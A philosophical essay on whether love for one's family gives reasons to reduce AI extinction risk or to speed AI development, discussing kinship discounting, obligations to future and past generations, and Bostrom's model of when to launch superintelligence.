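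Even an hour is too much to spend on voting if only the five people in the mother's family count. The US government values small reductions in the risk of death at around $10 million per life saved, as the philosopher William MacAskill noted in Tremlett's *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025). At that rate, the vote is worth five cents to her family. Edlin, Gelman and Noah Kaplan argued in 2007 that voting can still be rational for people who care about their fellow citizens. In a larger country, a single vote is less likely to decide the election, but it benefits more people if it does. This argument doesn't work for someone who votes only for her family's sake, because her family is no bigger in a larger country.

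Most voters have other reasons for going to the polls, though, and once they are there, voting for either candidate takes the same effort. Even a tiny benefit to their children is then a reason to prefer the candidate who would do more about AI, unless the candidates differ in some way that matters more to the children.

Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, offers another reason to vote. Nefsky argues that an act can help to bring something about without making a difference to whether it happens, so a vote for Hillary Clinton can be real progress towards her victory even if it doesn't decide the election. *What Is the Point of Helping?*, a response to Nefsky, calls such an act a "non-superfluous causal contribution". The idea is controversial, and even if it is correct, the help may be too slight to justify a large sacrifice. But a slight reason is enough for an act that takes little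 effort. Visitors to ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* can take action in support of a ban on superintelligence, and 29,455 people have signed Care2's *AI Insiders Put the Odds of Human Extinction at 10 Percent*, a petition asking Congress for binding safety laws. Nobody knows what one more signature achieves, but signing takes about a minute, which few parents would begrudge.

### People who do it for themselves and their families

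Several people who work on extinction risk, or argue for doing so, appeal to what they personally stand to lose. *Existential risk as common cause* makes the most general version of this appeal. Someone who believes that only art makes life worth living should pay attention to the ways the world might end, because nobody can enjoy art if everyone is dead. Someone who lives for her children has a stake in preventing extinction for the same reason. But she also has a stake in many things she can hardly affect, and her children may gain more if she spends her money on them instead.

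Tyler John, an AI researcher and grantmaker who took part in Tremlett's discussion, believes that improving the long-term future could do far more good than preventing extinction. Yet John spends more on preventing extinction, partly because "I'd really prefer not to die in my 30s". Greg Colbourn, a donor to a campaign for a global moratorium on AI, felt the same way about dying in middle age. Concern for their own survival may well motivate them. But John is choosing between two kinds of work that both have strong impartial support, much as a voter already at the polls can choose a candidate for her children's sake.

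John compared this preference to the choice of an effective altruist (someone who tries to do as much good as possible with the time and money they give) who takes time away from reducing extinction risk to care for family. John said that, on optimistic assumptions, this person values the family as much as an astronomical number of other people. Another participant, David Manheim, replied that effective altruism doesn't require this trade-off, because someone who gives the customary 10% of their income or time can devote the other 90% to personal things such as family. If Manheim is right, the mother can give for the sake of strangers without having to persuade herself that the gift is for her daughter.

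Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists in the world, makes a more emotional appeal in *Introducing LawZero*, the announcement of his AI safety organization. He compares AI development to driving up an unfamiliar mountain road in fog with his children, grandchild and students in the car. He writes that he is moved by love and not by fear for himself, but he means the love "of my children, of all the children", so even his appeal extends beyond his own family. Bengio also has far more influence over AI than most parents do.

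### People with unusual influence

Suppose an act costs *C* dollars, a person has *n* loved ones, and a small reduction in a loved one's risk of death is worth *V* dollars per life saved. The act is worth its cost for the loved ones' sake alone if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than *C*/(*nV*). With five loved ones and *V* at $10 million, a $4,600 gift would have to lower the risk by about one in 11,000 to meet this threshold, roughly 90,000 times as much as the mother's gift does. The reductions in this table are assumptions chosen to show the range.

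| Who acts | Fall in the risk of extinction | Expected lives saved among five loved ones | Worth to them at $10 million a life | Expected lives saved among 8.2 billion people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donor of $4,600 | 1 in a billion | 0.000000005 | 5 cents | 8 |
| Researcher, over a career | 1 in a million | 0.000005 | $50 | 8,200 |
| Legislator who gets a safety law passed | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0005 | $5,000 | 820,000 |
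| Laboratory head who stops a dangerous project | 1 in 100 | 0.05 | $500,000 | 82 million |

A laboratory head who could lower the risk by one percentage point would give a daughter with 70 years to live more than eight extra months of expected life. Love for her would by itself be a good reason to risk a career. Few decisions depend so heavily on one person, because a board can replace a cautious chief executive and a rival company can carry on with the work. It would help if several laboratory heads acted together. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind backed him within days, according to Care2. Calling for a slowdown is easy, but if those four people could actually slow the most dangerous work by agreeing to, each of them would have a reason to do so that hardly any other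 parent has.

Ordinary people can gain some influence by organizing. If a group like the one Molly Kinder proposed persuaded 100,000 parents to each do something that lowered the risk by one in a billion, its founder would have lowered it by one in 10,000. A reduction of about that size would benefit her own family just enough to justify a few thousand dollars' worth of effort. Most campaigns never reach that many people, and a founder can't know in advance whether hers will.

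### Whether care depends on results

Some parents will feel that this arithmetic misunderstands what it is to care for someone. They may think that a duty of care depends on the size of the danger, so a parent must do a great deal about a great danger even if she achieves very little. A father whose son has disappeared may search for years after the police have given up, and nobody would ask him to work out the expected benefit of each hour. A parent who dismissed a 10% chance of his son's death because he could only reduce it slightly would seem cold.

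Suppose a girl has a 10% chance of dying from one disease and a 0.1% chance of dying from another. A $4,600 drug lowers her risk from the first disease by one in a billion, and another drug at the same price cures the second. If her parents can afford only one drug, they must buy the cure, although the disease it treats is a hundred times less likely to kill her. So the size of a danger alone can't determine how much parents must spend on it.

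A great danger does require attention. The girl's parents should read about the common disease, ask her doctors about new treatments and be ready to pay if a better drug appears. A parent who takes the high estimates of AI risk seriously should likewise find out what would lower the risk, and act when she has a real chance to make a difference, such as a close vote on regulation or a campaign that is gaining members. Nefsky's point about the banner also applies to her if she only wants to show her daughter that she cares. An evening at home would show that better than a donation.

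## How far into the future partial concern reaches

The five people the mother loves are all alive. But parents usually care about their grandchildren too, including those not yet born, and human extinction would end every family line. If her partiality extends to all her descendants, her family is much larger than five, and an argument meant to avoid relying on the far future may rely on it after all. This depends on how quickly partiality fades with each generation, and on whether anyone can owe something to descendants who will never exist.

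### Discounting for kinship

Most people think they owe more to their children than to their grandchildren, and more to their grandchildren than to descendants they will never meet. In *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’?*, Mogensen (2019) defends a view of this kind, called discounting for kinship. It gives later generations less weight because they are more distantly related to us, not because they live later. Kinship need not be biological, so an adopted granddaughter can count as much as any other.

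Economists have long given less weight to the welfare of future people when they assess climate policy. The 𝛿 in Mogensen's title is their symbol for the yearly rate at which that weight shrinks. William Nordhaus set this rate at 1.5%. Nicholas Stern set it at 0.1%, and only to allow for the chance that humanity dies out. Apart from that risk, most moral philosophers think the rate should be zero, because being born later doesn't make anyone's needs less pressing. Mogensen replies that a man can care more about his wife than about other people without thinking that they have a lower moral status. A generation can care more about its own children in the same way.

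Derek Parfit objected in 1984 that kinship can't justify a constant discount rate. He argued that we owe our descendants what we owe everyone, plus something extra for kinship. Only the extra part can shrink as the generations pass, so a descendant's weight has to level off at the weight of a stranger, whereas under a constant rate it would keep falling. In Parfit's words, "We ought not to give *less* weight to effects on our own descendants." He also denied that kinship matters when people inflict grave harms, which Mogensen disputes.

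Mogensen accepts this and uses it to test how steep a discount can be. At 1.5% a year, someone's weight halves about every 47 years. Since 1.015<sup>500</sup> is about 1,710, one of us would count for as much as 1,710 of our descendants living 500 years from now. Those descendants can't count for less than strangers alive today, so anyone who discounts this steeply must also value one of us at least as much as 1,710 living strangers. Mogensen thinks this would take excessive clan loyalty, and suggests that a descendant's weight should never fall below about 1/500 of ours. That number is a judgement about how partial people may reasonably be, and someone who feels more strongly about family could choose a lower one.

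A discount that levels off can make a society's preferences change over time. Suppose people today can help either those alive in 2500 or a slightly larger number alive in 2525. Both groups are equally remote from them, so they should help the larger one. But the people of 2500 will be choosing between themselves and their children's generation, and may want to undo the plan. Economists usually require a society's preferences to stay consistent over time, and the philosopher John Broome calls it incoherent when they don't. Mogensen answers that consistency is required only within a single mind. If one woman believes something and her neighbour denies it, neither is being inconsistent. The people of 2500 will be different people with different relatives, so they can rank the two groups differently without anyone having made a mistake.

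Mogensen thinks people are required to favour closer kin somewhat, but permitted to favour them much more. A father who buys his child an expensive present, when he could have bought a cheap one and given the difference to children in extreme poverty, treats his own child's welfare as hundreds or thousands of times more important than theirs. Most people would allow him to do this, but nobody thinks he has to. Most of the discount on distant descendants is likewise optional, so a grandmother who gives them more weight does nothing wrong.

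### Counting descendants

Each generation of descendants is more distantly related than the one before, but it may also be larger. Suppose a woman gives herself a weight of 1, everyone in her line has two children, and the weight that kinship adds halves with each generation, as the share of her genes does. Her two children count for 1/2 each and her four grandchildren for 1/4 each, so every generation counts for 1 in total, and the sum grows without limit as generations are added. If the weight instead falls to a third with each generation, her children count for 2/3 together and her grandchildren for 4/9, and the total for all her descendants never exceeds 2.

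If everyone has *b* children and each person counts *w* times as much as someone in the previous generation, generation *n* counts for (*bw*)<sup>*n*</sup> in total. The sum over all future generations is finite only if *bw* is less than 1, in which case it equals *bw*/(1 − *bw*).

| Children each | Weight in each new generation | All children | All grandchildren | Tenth generation | All later generations |
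|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Half | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.06 | 3 |
| 2 | A third | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.02 | 2 |
| 2 | Half | 1 | 1 | 1 | No limit |
| 3 | Half | 1.5 | 2.25 | 58 | No limit |

Partiality towards kin limits concern for the far future only if it fades faster than the number of descendants grows. People in rich countries have an average of about 1.5 children, and at that rate even concern that halves with each generation fades fast enough.

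The calculation treats all these descendants as different people, which can't be true for long. After 33 doublings the woman would have 8.6 billion descendants in a single generation, more than the number of people now alive. In a population that isn't growing, many people would descend from her through several lines well before then. The totals don't change if each line adds its own weight, but if each person counts only once, the halving sum levels off at about 34.

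Even if the sum of the weights has no limit, it can grow too slowly to matter. The mother's $4,600 gift was worth about a cent to each person she loves, so for her family alone to justify it, she would need 460,000 people of full weight. If each generation counts as one such person, that would take more than eleven million years. If the weight falls to a third with each generation, all her descendants together add the equivalent of two people. If everyone in the family has three children and the weight halves with each generation, she would need only 30 generations, but the last would contain about 200 trillion people, more than Earth could hold.

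These sums count only the extra weight that kinship adds. A distant descendant also has the weight of any stranger, which doesn't decrease over generations, and enough future strangers can outweigh everyone alive. Someone who cares about the far future for that reason is relying on natural duties and impartial aggregation, as longtermists do.

### Partiality shared by everyone alive

Discounting for kinship seems to apply only within families. A childless couple in Norway may be no more closely related to the people of Bangladesh today than to those who will live there in 2200, so kinship gives them no reason to favour one group over the other. Discounting for kinship also gives each person a different discount, but governments negotiating a treaty need a common one.

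Mogensen's solution is global collectivism, the idea that everyone now alive can have reasons of partiality together. Suppose Hiroko's son Kasei and Nadezhda's daughter Nikki are drowning, along with Zoya, a stranger to them all. Neither mother can save anyone alone, but together they can save exactly two people. If Nikki is saved, Nadezhda has no reason of her own to prefer that the other be Kasei rather than Zoya. Likewise, if Kasei is saved, Hiroko has no reason of her own to prefer Nikki to Zoya. But the two mothers together clearly have most reason to save their own two children. Mogensen argues that the whole living generation may likewise have more reason to care about the next generation, its children, than about later ones. He thinks this collective point of view is the right one for problems that require international coordination, and mentions risks from AI among them.

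From this point of view no living person is a stranger, but the group still can't discount its descendants as steeply as it likes. The philosopher Alex Dietz pointed out to Mogensen that human beings might have been living on other planets, and it is a moral accident that there are none. The group therefore has to ask how it would have treated such people, and the limit of about 1/500 applies again. If 10<sup>14</sup> people are still to come, the smallest of Greaves and MacAskill's estimates, then at 1/500 each they count for as much as 200 billion living people, about 24 times the present population. Mogensen accepts that, even with the discount, people today may have to make very great sacrifices for those not yet born.

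Mogensen leaves open how the group's partiality is related to that of its members. The group can't inherit a parent's reason, because it isn't a parent. Adding up its members' concern doesn't work either. In a stable population, if each of a child's two parents gives the child half weight, the child gets full weight. If each of four grandparents gives a grandchild a quarter, the grandchild also gets full weight, so the discount disappears. Global collectivism therefore requires a partiality that belongs to the group itself. He also leaves open whether the group's reasons bind any of its members, so the mother can't yet conclude from them that she should make her gift.

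### Whether anyone can owe it to descendants that they be born

All these weights apply to the welfare of people who will exist. Humanity will still have descendants under climate change, even if today's policies affect who they are, whereas extinction would leave none. People have special obligations to particular individuals, and nobody has a relationship with someone who never exists. A couple who decide against a third child don't wrong that child, though they may disappoint their own parents.

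Some philosophers apply this reasoning to humanity as a whole. *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* (Beard and Kaczmarek, 2019) reports that Elizabeth Finneron-Burns and Johann Frick both deny that preventing many good future lives is part of what makes causing extinction wrong. The economist Partha Dasgupta takes a milder position. He imagines a choice between giving a dying person 50 more happy years and letting that person die but creating someone else who would have 50 equally happy years. The total welfare is the same, yet many people feel a stronger reason to save the existing person. *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, also by Beard and Kaczmarek, describes a much stricter view, on which benefits to people who don't exist yet have no value. Someone who held it would discount the future at the rate living people die, about 0.8%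 a year.

Special obligations can extend to some people who are not yet born. If an AI catastrophe happens in 2060, it will kill people born in 2040, whose parents will have owed them protection. A couple who plan to have children can therefore already have a reason to reduce the risk for those children's sake. But if everyone dies in 2060, nobody will be born in 2080 to have been wronged. Kinship can require people to make the lives of any descendants go well, but this duty doesn't require them to make sure they have descendants. A special duty to ensure that future generations exist has to be owed to someone who exists or has existed. The parents Cripps describes, who protect future grandchildren for their daughter's sake, have a duty of this kind.

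### Owing the future to the living and the dead

Samuel Scheffler's *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) suggests that the living have a large stake in whether later generations exist. Scheffler imagines that everyone alive has become infertile, so nobody will die early but nobody else will be born. He predicts that many people would lose confidence in what they were doing. A cancer researcher whose work might take decades to produce results would wonder what it was for, and perhaps a novelist or a teacher would too. He concludes that in some ways the survival of strangers not yet born matters more to people than their own survival. If he is right, a mother who wants her daughter to have a worthwhile life has a reason, for her daughter's sake, to want humanity to continue after her daughter's death.

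The prediction is a guess about how people would react, and some might react more like Julia Wise's older children, who were glad to be alive anyway. The argument also doesn't reach very far into the future. Scheffler discusses the boy in *Annie Hall* who stops doing his homework because the universe is expanding. Nobody takes the boy seriously. A few more centuries would probably be enough for the cancer researcher, and it makes little difference to her whether a billion or a trillion people benefit from her work.

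Communities can last longer than any one person's projects. *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations* (Lloyd 2021) describes the communitarian philosopher Avner de-Shalit's view that people should give priority to members of their own moral community, which can extend across generations. On this view, nearness in time matters only to the extent that it goes with membership. A religious community that has recited the same prayers for two thousand years might extend very far into the future, while a secular family's values might change beyond recognition in two hundred years. Beard and Kaczmarek make a related suggestion about projects so large that several generations must cooperate to complete them, which they call Burkean after Edmund Burke, who described society as a partnership between the living, the dead and those who are to be born. Both ideas help with the problem of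 existence, because a community or project exists now and people can owe it to fellow members to keep it going. But a duty to fellow members is weaker than a duty to one's daughter, and people who care little for any tradition may not have it.

People may also owe it to past generations to keep humanity going. Kaczmarek and Beard (2019), in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past*, argue that even if everyone alive agreed to let humanity end, doing so would wrong the people who gave up life, limb or livelihood for posterity, because it would make their sacrifices less worthwhile. In their main example, a stranger named Michael gives part of his liver to Jeff, who would otherwise die, and shortens his own life by ten years. Jeff then drinks heavily and dies of cirrhosis four months later. Most people would say that Jeff has wronged Michael, although Michael asked for nothing in return.

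Finneron-Burns (2021), in *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness*, objects that the argument leaves unclear what it means to realize the benefits of a sacrifice, and assumes without support that being brought into existence can benefit someone. She also denies that wasting a sacrifice breaks any trust, since the living made no agreement with the dead. In her example, someone gives the neighbours a million dollars, hoping they will save it for their children's education. She thinks the neighbours betray nobody if they redo the kitchen instead.

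Kaczmarek and Beard, in *Do We Owe the Past a Future?*, answer that the neighbours betray the giver's trust but may be justified, because saving the money would have required a sacrifice from them too. A sacrifice can also be more or less worthwhile, so there is no need for a point at which its benefits have been fully realized. They point out that most people think being brought into a miserable life can harm a child, so it is odd to deny that being brought into a good life can be a benefit. People are also grateful to Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who helped to avert a nuclear war during a false alarm, including many who would never have been born if that war had happened.

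The liver case is convincing, but Jeff knew what Michael had given up and for whom. Most people who made sacrifices for posterity were probably thinking of their children and grandchildren, who have already had much of the benefit. Kaczmarek and Beard also accept that nobody can be obliged to make a greater sacrifice than the original one. A man whose grandmother cleaned offices at night so that his father could study may well owe it to her not to waste what she made possible, but it is hard to believe that he owes it to her to make sure a trillion future people exist.

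### Whether nearness in time itself creates duties

Lloyd goes further than Mogensen and de-Shalit. He argues that nearness in time always strengthens some duties, including the duty to save lives, whether or not the people are related or share a community. He imagines a woman who will spend the rest of her life in a bunker with two missiles. One will destroy a town of 5,000 people in five days, and the other a town of 6,000 in seventy years. She can stop only one. Many of the people Lloyd has asked think she should save the smaller town.

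Survey evidence is less definite. In a 2003 study by Shane Frederick, 64% of people said that a death from pollution 100 years from now was as bad as one next year. But when Frederick asked how many lives a programme would have to save 100 years from now to be as good as saving 100 lives today, the median answer was 324, a discount rate of about 1.2% a year.

Lloyd explains the intuition by what he calls a region of moral concern, which contains every future event a person could influence without breaking the laws of physics. The woman's region today is nearly the same as the region the first town's residents will have in five days, since she and they can still affect the next seventy years. By the time the second town's missile comes, its residents can no longer affect those years. Lloyd argues that sharing this burden is a relationship that creates special obligations, much as friendship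 does. If he is right, everyone alive has a slight special obligation to everyone else alive, and the mother's concern for billions of strangers comes partly from special obligation. But his explanation covers only moral agents, which seems to leave out newborn babies.

Beard and Kaczmarek doubt that shared burdens create such obligations. In their example, George is divorced from Jane, now a stranger to him, but they have the same duties to their two children, the dog and the maid. Jane and their daughter Judy are trapped in a burning building, and George can save only one of them. If sharing duties created strong obligations, he might have to save Jane. Lloyd avoids this result by counting what people could influence instead of the duties they actually have. But then it is hard to see why an overlap in what two people could influence should matter morally, since two people who merely could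 have committed a crime together owe each other nothing for it.

They prefer a different reason for favouring the present, which they illustrate with miners trapped in two shafts. Miners can crawl from shaft A to shaft B but not back, so only those in A can help the injured there, while people from both shafts can help the injured in B. For everyone to receive equal care, the miners in A should pay more attention to their own injured. People alive today are like the miners in A, because later generations can't come back to help them. This is a good reason to leave some future problems to future people, but it is also a reason to deal with AI now if the danger is near, because later generations can't prevent an extinction that happens before their time.

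Lloyd agrees with Mogensen that the discount must level off, since there is a general duty to save anyone, but they disagree about where. Lloyd finds it plausible that a life in the very distant future counts for less than 1/500 of a life now. That discount would make malaria nets a better use of money than reducing the risk of engineered pandemics, even on a favourable estimate of what the pandemic work achieves. It wouldn't make nets better than AI safety if Greaves and MacAskill's figures are right, because on those figures $100 spent on AI safety does 4,000 times as much good as $100 spent on nets, before any discount. Even if each future life counted for only 1/1,710 of a life now, the $100 would do as much good as saving 0.06 lives now, compared with 0.025 for nets. Someone who thinks that people who are never born have no claim to be born will reject that calculation at any discount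 rate.

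## Old and ill relatives as a reason for faster AI

Special obligations also extend to people who may not have long to live. A woman whose father has Alzheimer's disease owes him care now, and if advanced AI could cure him, every year of delay makes it more likely that he will die before the cure arrives. The argument from special obligations must therefore consider how AI might help the people someone loves, as well as the harms discussed so far.

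The case for speed has much the same structure as the case for caution. Its premises are that people must help relatives who are dangerously ill, that AI could cure those relatives, and that slowing AI makes them less likely to live to be cured. The conclusion is that people should oppose slowing it. Someone can accept this without caring about the far future or counting strangers equally with family. As with extinction risk, one person can hardly affect when a cure arrives, so the argument is mainly about which policies a loving relative should want.

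### The patient who will die without surgery

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who made his name by warning about extinction, makes the most detailed case for faster AI in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering bypass surgery. The patient may die on the operating table, but without the operation he will die soon anyway. Similarly, about 170,000 people die every day, and everyone else now alive is on course to die too. Bostrom therefore rejects the common comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette, in which a healthy person risks his life for nothing.

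Bostrom takes a person-affecting view and counts only people who are already alive. He first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With it, medicine might keep everyone's yearly risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's in a rich country, which is about 0.07%. Life expectancy would then be about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which means *x* is below 97.1%.

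The general formula also allows for changes in the quality of life. If *m*<sub>0</sub> and *m*<sub>1</sub> are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and *q*<sub>0</sub> and *q*<sub>1</sub> are the quality of a year of life before and after, launching is better than never launching if

*x* < 1 − (*q*<sub>0</sub>*m*<sub>1</sub>) / (*q*<sub>1</sub>*m*<sub>0</sub>).

At a constant death rate, life expectancy is one divided by that rate. So if quality of life stays the same, the highest acceptable risk is one minus the old life expectancy divided by the new one. If superintelligence added only 20 years, raising life expectancy from 40 to 60, the highest acceptable risk would fall to 33.3%. If it also made each year twice as good, the highest acceptable risk would be 66.7%.

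The 97% figure is the level of risk at which an immediate launch stops raising average life expectancy, and Bostrom doesn't recommend taking such a risk. It also assumes that superintelligence would more or less abolish ageing, which nobody can be sure is possible. The calculation leaves out future generations, but it is still impartial because it gives a year of any living person's life the same weight. A parent who cares most about her own family has to do a different calculation.

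### How long to wait for safer AI

People can also launch superintelligence later, when it may be safer. Suppose the risk is 20% today and safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Waiting one year lowers the risk to 18%, a gain of two percentage points. But someone with 40 years left has about a 2.5% chance of dying during that year and missing an 80% chance of a very long life, which is a loss of about two percentage points. The gain and loss nearly balance in the first year, and the gain shrinks each year after that, so a long wait isn't worthwhile.

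Bostrom's formula for the best delay, in years, is

*t* = (1/*r*) ln[*p*<sub>0</sub>(*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*) / (*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>)],

where *p*<sub>0</sub> is the risk today and *r* is the rate at which safety research reduces it. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, it is best to launch immediately. In the example the formula gives eight months.

He then changes the assumptions one at a time. Discounting later years of life favours waiting, because it greatly reduces the value of the centuries people might gain but barely reduces the weight given to the danger of dying soon. Assuming that life is better after the launch favours hurrying. Risk aversion also favours waiting. Few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them immediately, and Bostrom uses a typical measure of this reluctance from health economics. These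 are the best delays when safety research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year.

| Assumptions | Risk today 5% | Risk today 20% | Risk today 50% | Risk today 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Later years discounted at 3% a year | None | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Discounting, and life twice as good after the launch | None | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
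| Discounting, a better life and risk aversion | None | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

The speed of safety research matters as much as the size of the risk. If researchers could halve the risk every year, the best delay at a 50% risk would be 3.9 years on the simplest assumptions, because the danger would soon be small. If they could reduce it by only 1% a year, the best choice in the model would be to launch immediately, because people would die faster than the risk fell. Many people would instead see slow progress as a reason not to launch at all, which is the model's result at a 50% risk with a 3% discount rate and no progress.

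Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after the first sufficiently capable systems exist, when researchers can test them directly. He therefore leans towards developing such systems quickly and then pausing for some months or a few years before full deployment, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He adds that a badly designed pause could drive the work into secret or military projects, and that his models don't by themselves support any particular policy.

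### A child and a grandparent

An average over everyone alive hides a conflict within most families. Bostrom notes that old and ill people have the most to gain from an early launch because they are the least able to wait for a safer one. The table applies his formulas to a hypothetical child who can expect to live another 75 years and a grandparent who can expect another nine. Its last two rows assume a life expectancy of 1,400 years after a successful launch and a risk that falls by 10% a year.

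| | Child (75 years left) | Average person (40 years left) | Grandparent (9 years left) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest acceptable risk if AI adds 20 years | 21% | 33% | 69% |
| Highest acceptable risk if AI raises life expectancy to 1,400 years | 95% | 97% | 99% |
| Risk above which it is better to wait | 11% | 19% | 51% |
| Best delay if the risk today is 20% | 6 years | 8 months | None |

The child's and the grandparent's interests differ most on whether to wait. The table understates the child's interest in delay because the formula assumes that her chance of dying is the same every year. A child is very unlikely to die in the next ten years, so she loses almost nothing by waiting.

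Now suppose a ten-year delay would cut the risk of catastrophe from 15% to 10%, and the grandparent has a 60% chance of dying in the meantime. The child's chance of living to benefit from AI rises by 5 percentage points, from 85% to 90%. The grandparent's falls by 49 points, from 85% to 36%, because the grandparent has only a 40% chance of surviving the delay and the launch then has a 90% chance of success.

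That comparison leaves out what each of them loses if the launch goes wrong: 75 years for the child and nine for the grandparent. If AI adds 20 years to a life, the ten-year delay adds almost six years to the child's life expectancy and takes between eight and nine from the grandparent's. This assumes that the child survives the delay, and that a grandparent who does so would have about four years left without AI. A family with two children and one grandparent should then prefer to wait. If AI raises life expectancy to 1,400 years, the delay adds 80 years for the child and takes away about 680 from the grandparent, so a family would need nine children for their gains to outweigh one grandparent's loss. The case for speed therefore depends much more on the hope of abolishing ageing than on the hope of ordinary cures.

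It also depends on how quickly those cures would arrive. Bostrom doubts that systems just short of superintelligence would reduce death rates quickly, because new treatments must go through long clinical trials and then reach patients around the world. A superintelligence's treatments might face the same obstacles, at least at first. If they took ten years to reach the grandparent, an immediate launch would give him a 34% chance of benefiting instead of 85%.

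Other medical advances might save him too. If people became confident that such advances would reduce age-related decline by 90% within five years, Bostrom says, it might make sense to postpone superintelligence for 50 years, since most people now alive could still expect to see it. One critic complained that an argument on behalf of the living should take such advances seriously. Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher who wants faster development, replied, correctly, that Bostrom had modelled them. But Bostrom didn't estimate how likely they are, and the best policy for a family with a sick grandparent could depend on that. A daughter who wants her father cured has a clear reason to support AI tools for medical research, but she has a reason to support superintelligence only if those tools are unlikely to be enough.

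### Whether love of parents and love of children cancel out

Bostrom considers whether people's concern for their relatives changes the best time to launch AI. An old woman might want a later launch than is best for her, because her grandchildren have many years to lose. But a young man might want an earlier launch than is best for him, because his parents are closer to death. Bostrom concludes that concern for kin "might total up to roughly a wash".

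That may be true of how much people care in total across a population, but it is less plausible as a claim about what they owe. A parent's duty to a young child is easier to justify than a grown son's duty to his father. Most people would think badly of a man who exposed his daughter to serious danger to prolong his father's life, even if he loved them equally.

A grandfather can also release his family from a duty to him, which a six-year-old can't do. Many grandparents would refuse to let a grandchild run a substantial risk for their sake, and Bostrom mentions in a note that an old person with a beloved grandchild may prefer a slower timeline. If the grandfather asks his family to put the child first, his son no longer has much reason to support faster AI for the old man's sake.

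His son should ask him, though, because relatives are poor judges of how much old people want to live. Bostrom cites a study in which hospital patients aged 80 and over were asked how much of a remaining year they would give up for excellent health. More than two-thirds would give up at most a month. The people who made decisions for them consistently underestimated how reluctant the patients were to lose time. A son who assumes that his father has had a full life and wouldn't mind missing the cure may well be wrong.

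Even if the two kinds of concern balanced across a whole society, they wouldn't balance in every family. A childless woman with two ailing parents has a family reason to want faster AI, while a couple with three healthy children and no living parents has a family reason to want caution. All families have a reason to want to avoid extinction, but the cures matter much more to some than to others. This difference is a weakness in the argument from special obligations as a basis for public policy.

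A dying child is the hardest case for caution. Suppose a girl has an illness that will kill her in two years, and a successful superintelligence would cure it and give her another 75. She would almost certainly die during a ten-year delay. By Bostrom's first formula, her parents should prefer an immediate launch to none at any risk below 97%, even if AI never extended anyone's life beyond today's normal lifespan. Their duty to protect her is as strong as any a parent can have, and she would lose at most two years if the launch went wrong. The same preference may not be right for her other relatives. If she has a healthy brother, a 15% risk would endanger 75 years of his life.

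### Barnett's appeal to living relatives

When Bostrom's paper appeared, Barnett defended it on the grounds that most people care mainly about themselves, their immediate family, their children and their friends, all of whom are alive now. He wrote that the people who would suffer from a pause "are not abstractions" and include his readers' own parents. He accepted that most people have some concern for the future of humanity, but doubted that it outweighs their concern about developing Alzheimer's disease or losing their parents.

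Barnett's evidence is mixed. He points to falling birth rates, to the way people discount the future in managing their money, and to political debates that are nearly always about people now alive. Birth rates show little about how much people care for posterity, since high housing costs may lead a couple to have one child instead of three. Saving too little for retirement is also poor evidence that people care only about the living, because those who do it harm themselves, and they are alive now. He also cites a more relevant survey, in which people asked in the simplest terms did not find human extinction uniquely bad. But people who think extinction is only as bad as the deaths it causes still have an excellent reason to avoid it, because it would kill their families.

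So even if Barnett is right about whom people love, he could be wrong to favor faster AI development. A father who cares only about living relatives has to compare the chance that AI will save them with the chance that it will kill them. Barnett admits that his case for acceleration depends "in large part on the risk being low". He thinks a violent AI takeover is unlikely, that a pause wouldn't make one much less likely, and that a peaceful transfer of power to AI might not be bad. If he is right about the risk, Bostrom's model supports him, since at a risk of 1%, launching at once comes out best under nearly every assumption. But readers need evidence about AI to judge whether the risk is that low, however much they love their parents.

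In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who has written about AI risk for years, objects to Bostrom's whole approach. He thinks most people's preferences are nothing like the ones in Bostrom's models. If ordinary people were asked what chance of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept in order to live to 1,000, he doubts they would say 95%, 20% or even 1%. He thinks they would more likely dismiss the question as absurd. Häggström also cares about generations not yet born, whom Bostrom leaves out of his discussion of concern for others.

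The guess about ordinary people is plausible, but it doesn't settle what they should want for a dying relative. People who dismiss the idea of living to 1,000 may feel differently about a mother with cancer, and many families already agree to dangerous treatments for much smaller gains. Häggström's objection is strongest against the 1,400-year figure. That figure makes the grandparent's loss so much greater than the child's gain, so a family that doesn't value extreme longevity should be much more willing to wait.

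Readers made related objections in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, wrote that people want things that a count of healthy years leaves out, such as happy lives for their children, a world that doesn't end and a world they can understand. Bostrom agreed that they do, and replied that wanting one's children to be happy favours a later launch, while wanting one's parents to be happy favours an earlier one. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, compared the paper's moral outlook to a sociopath's. By the same reasoning, he argued, earlier generations should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality, in which case humanity might have died out long ago.

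Habryka's comparison with a sociopath is unfair to someone who wants AI to cure his mother. Habryka makes a better point about earlier generations. Suppose people in 1900 could have accepted a 15% risk of extinction in return for a medicine that would have saved their dying parents. They would have loved their parents as deeply as anyone does today, yet their great-grandchildren are glad that nobody took the gamble. On a strict person-affecting view, the great-grandchildren's interests don't count against the gamble, since they weren't alive yet. But the people of 1900 also had living children, and many would have declined for the children's sake alone.

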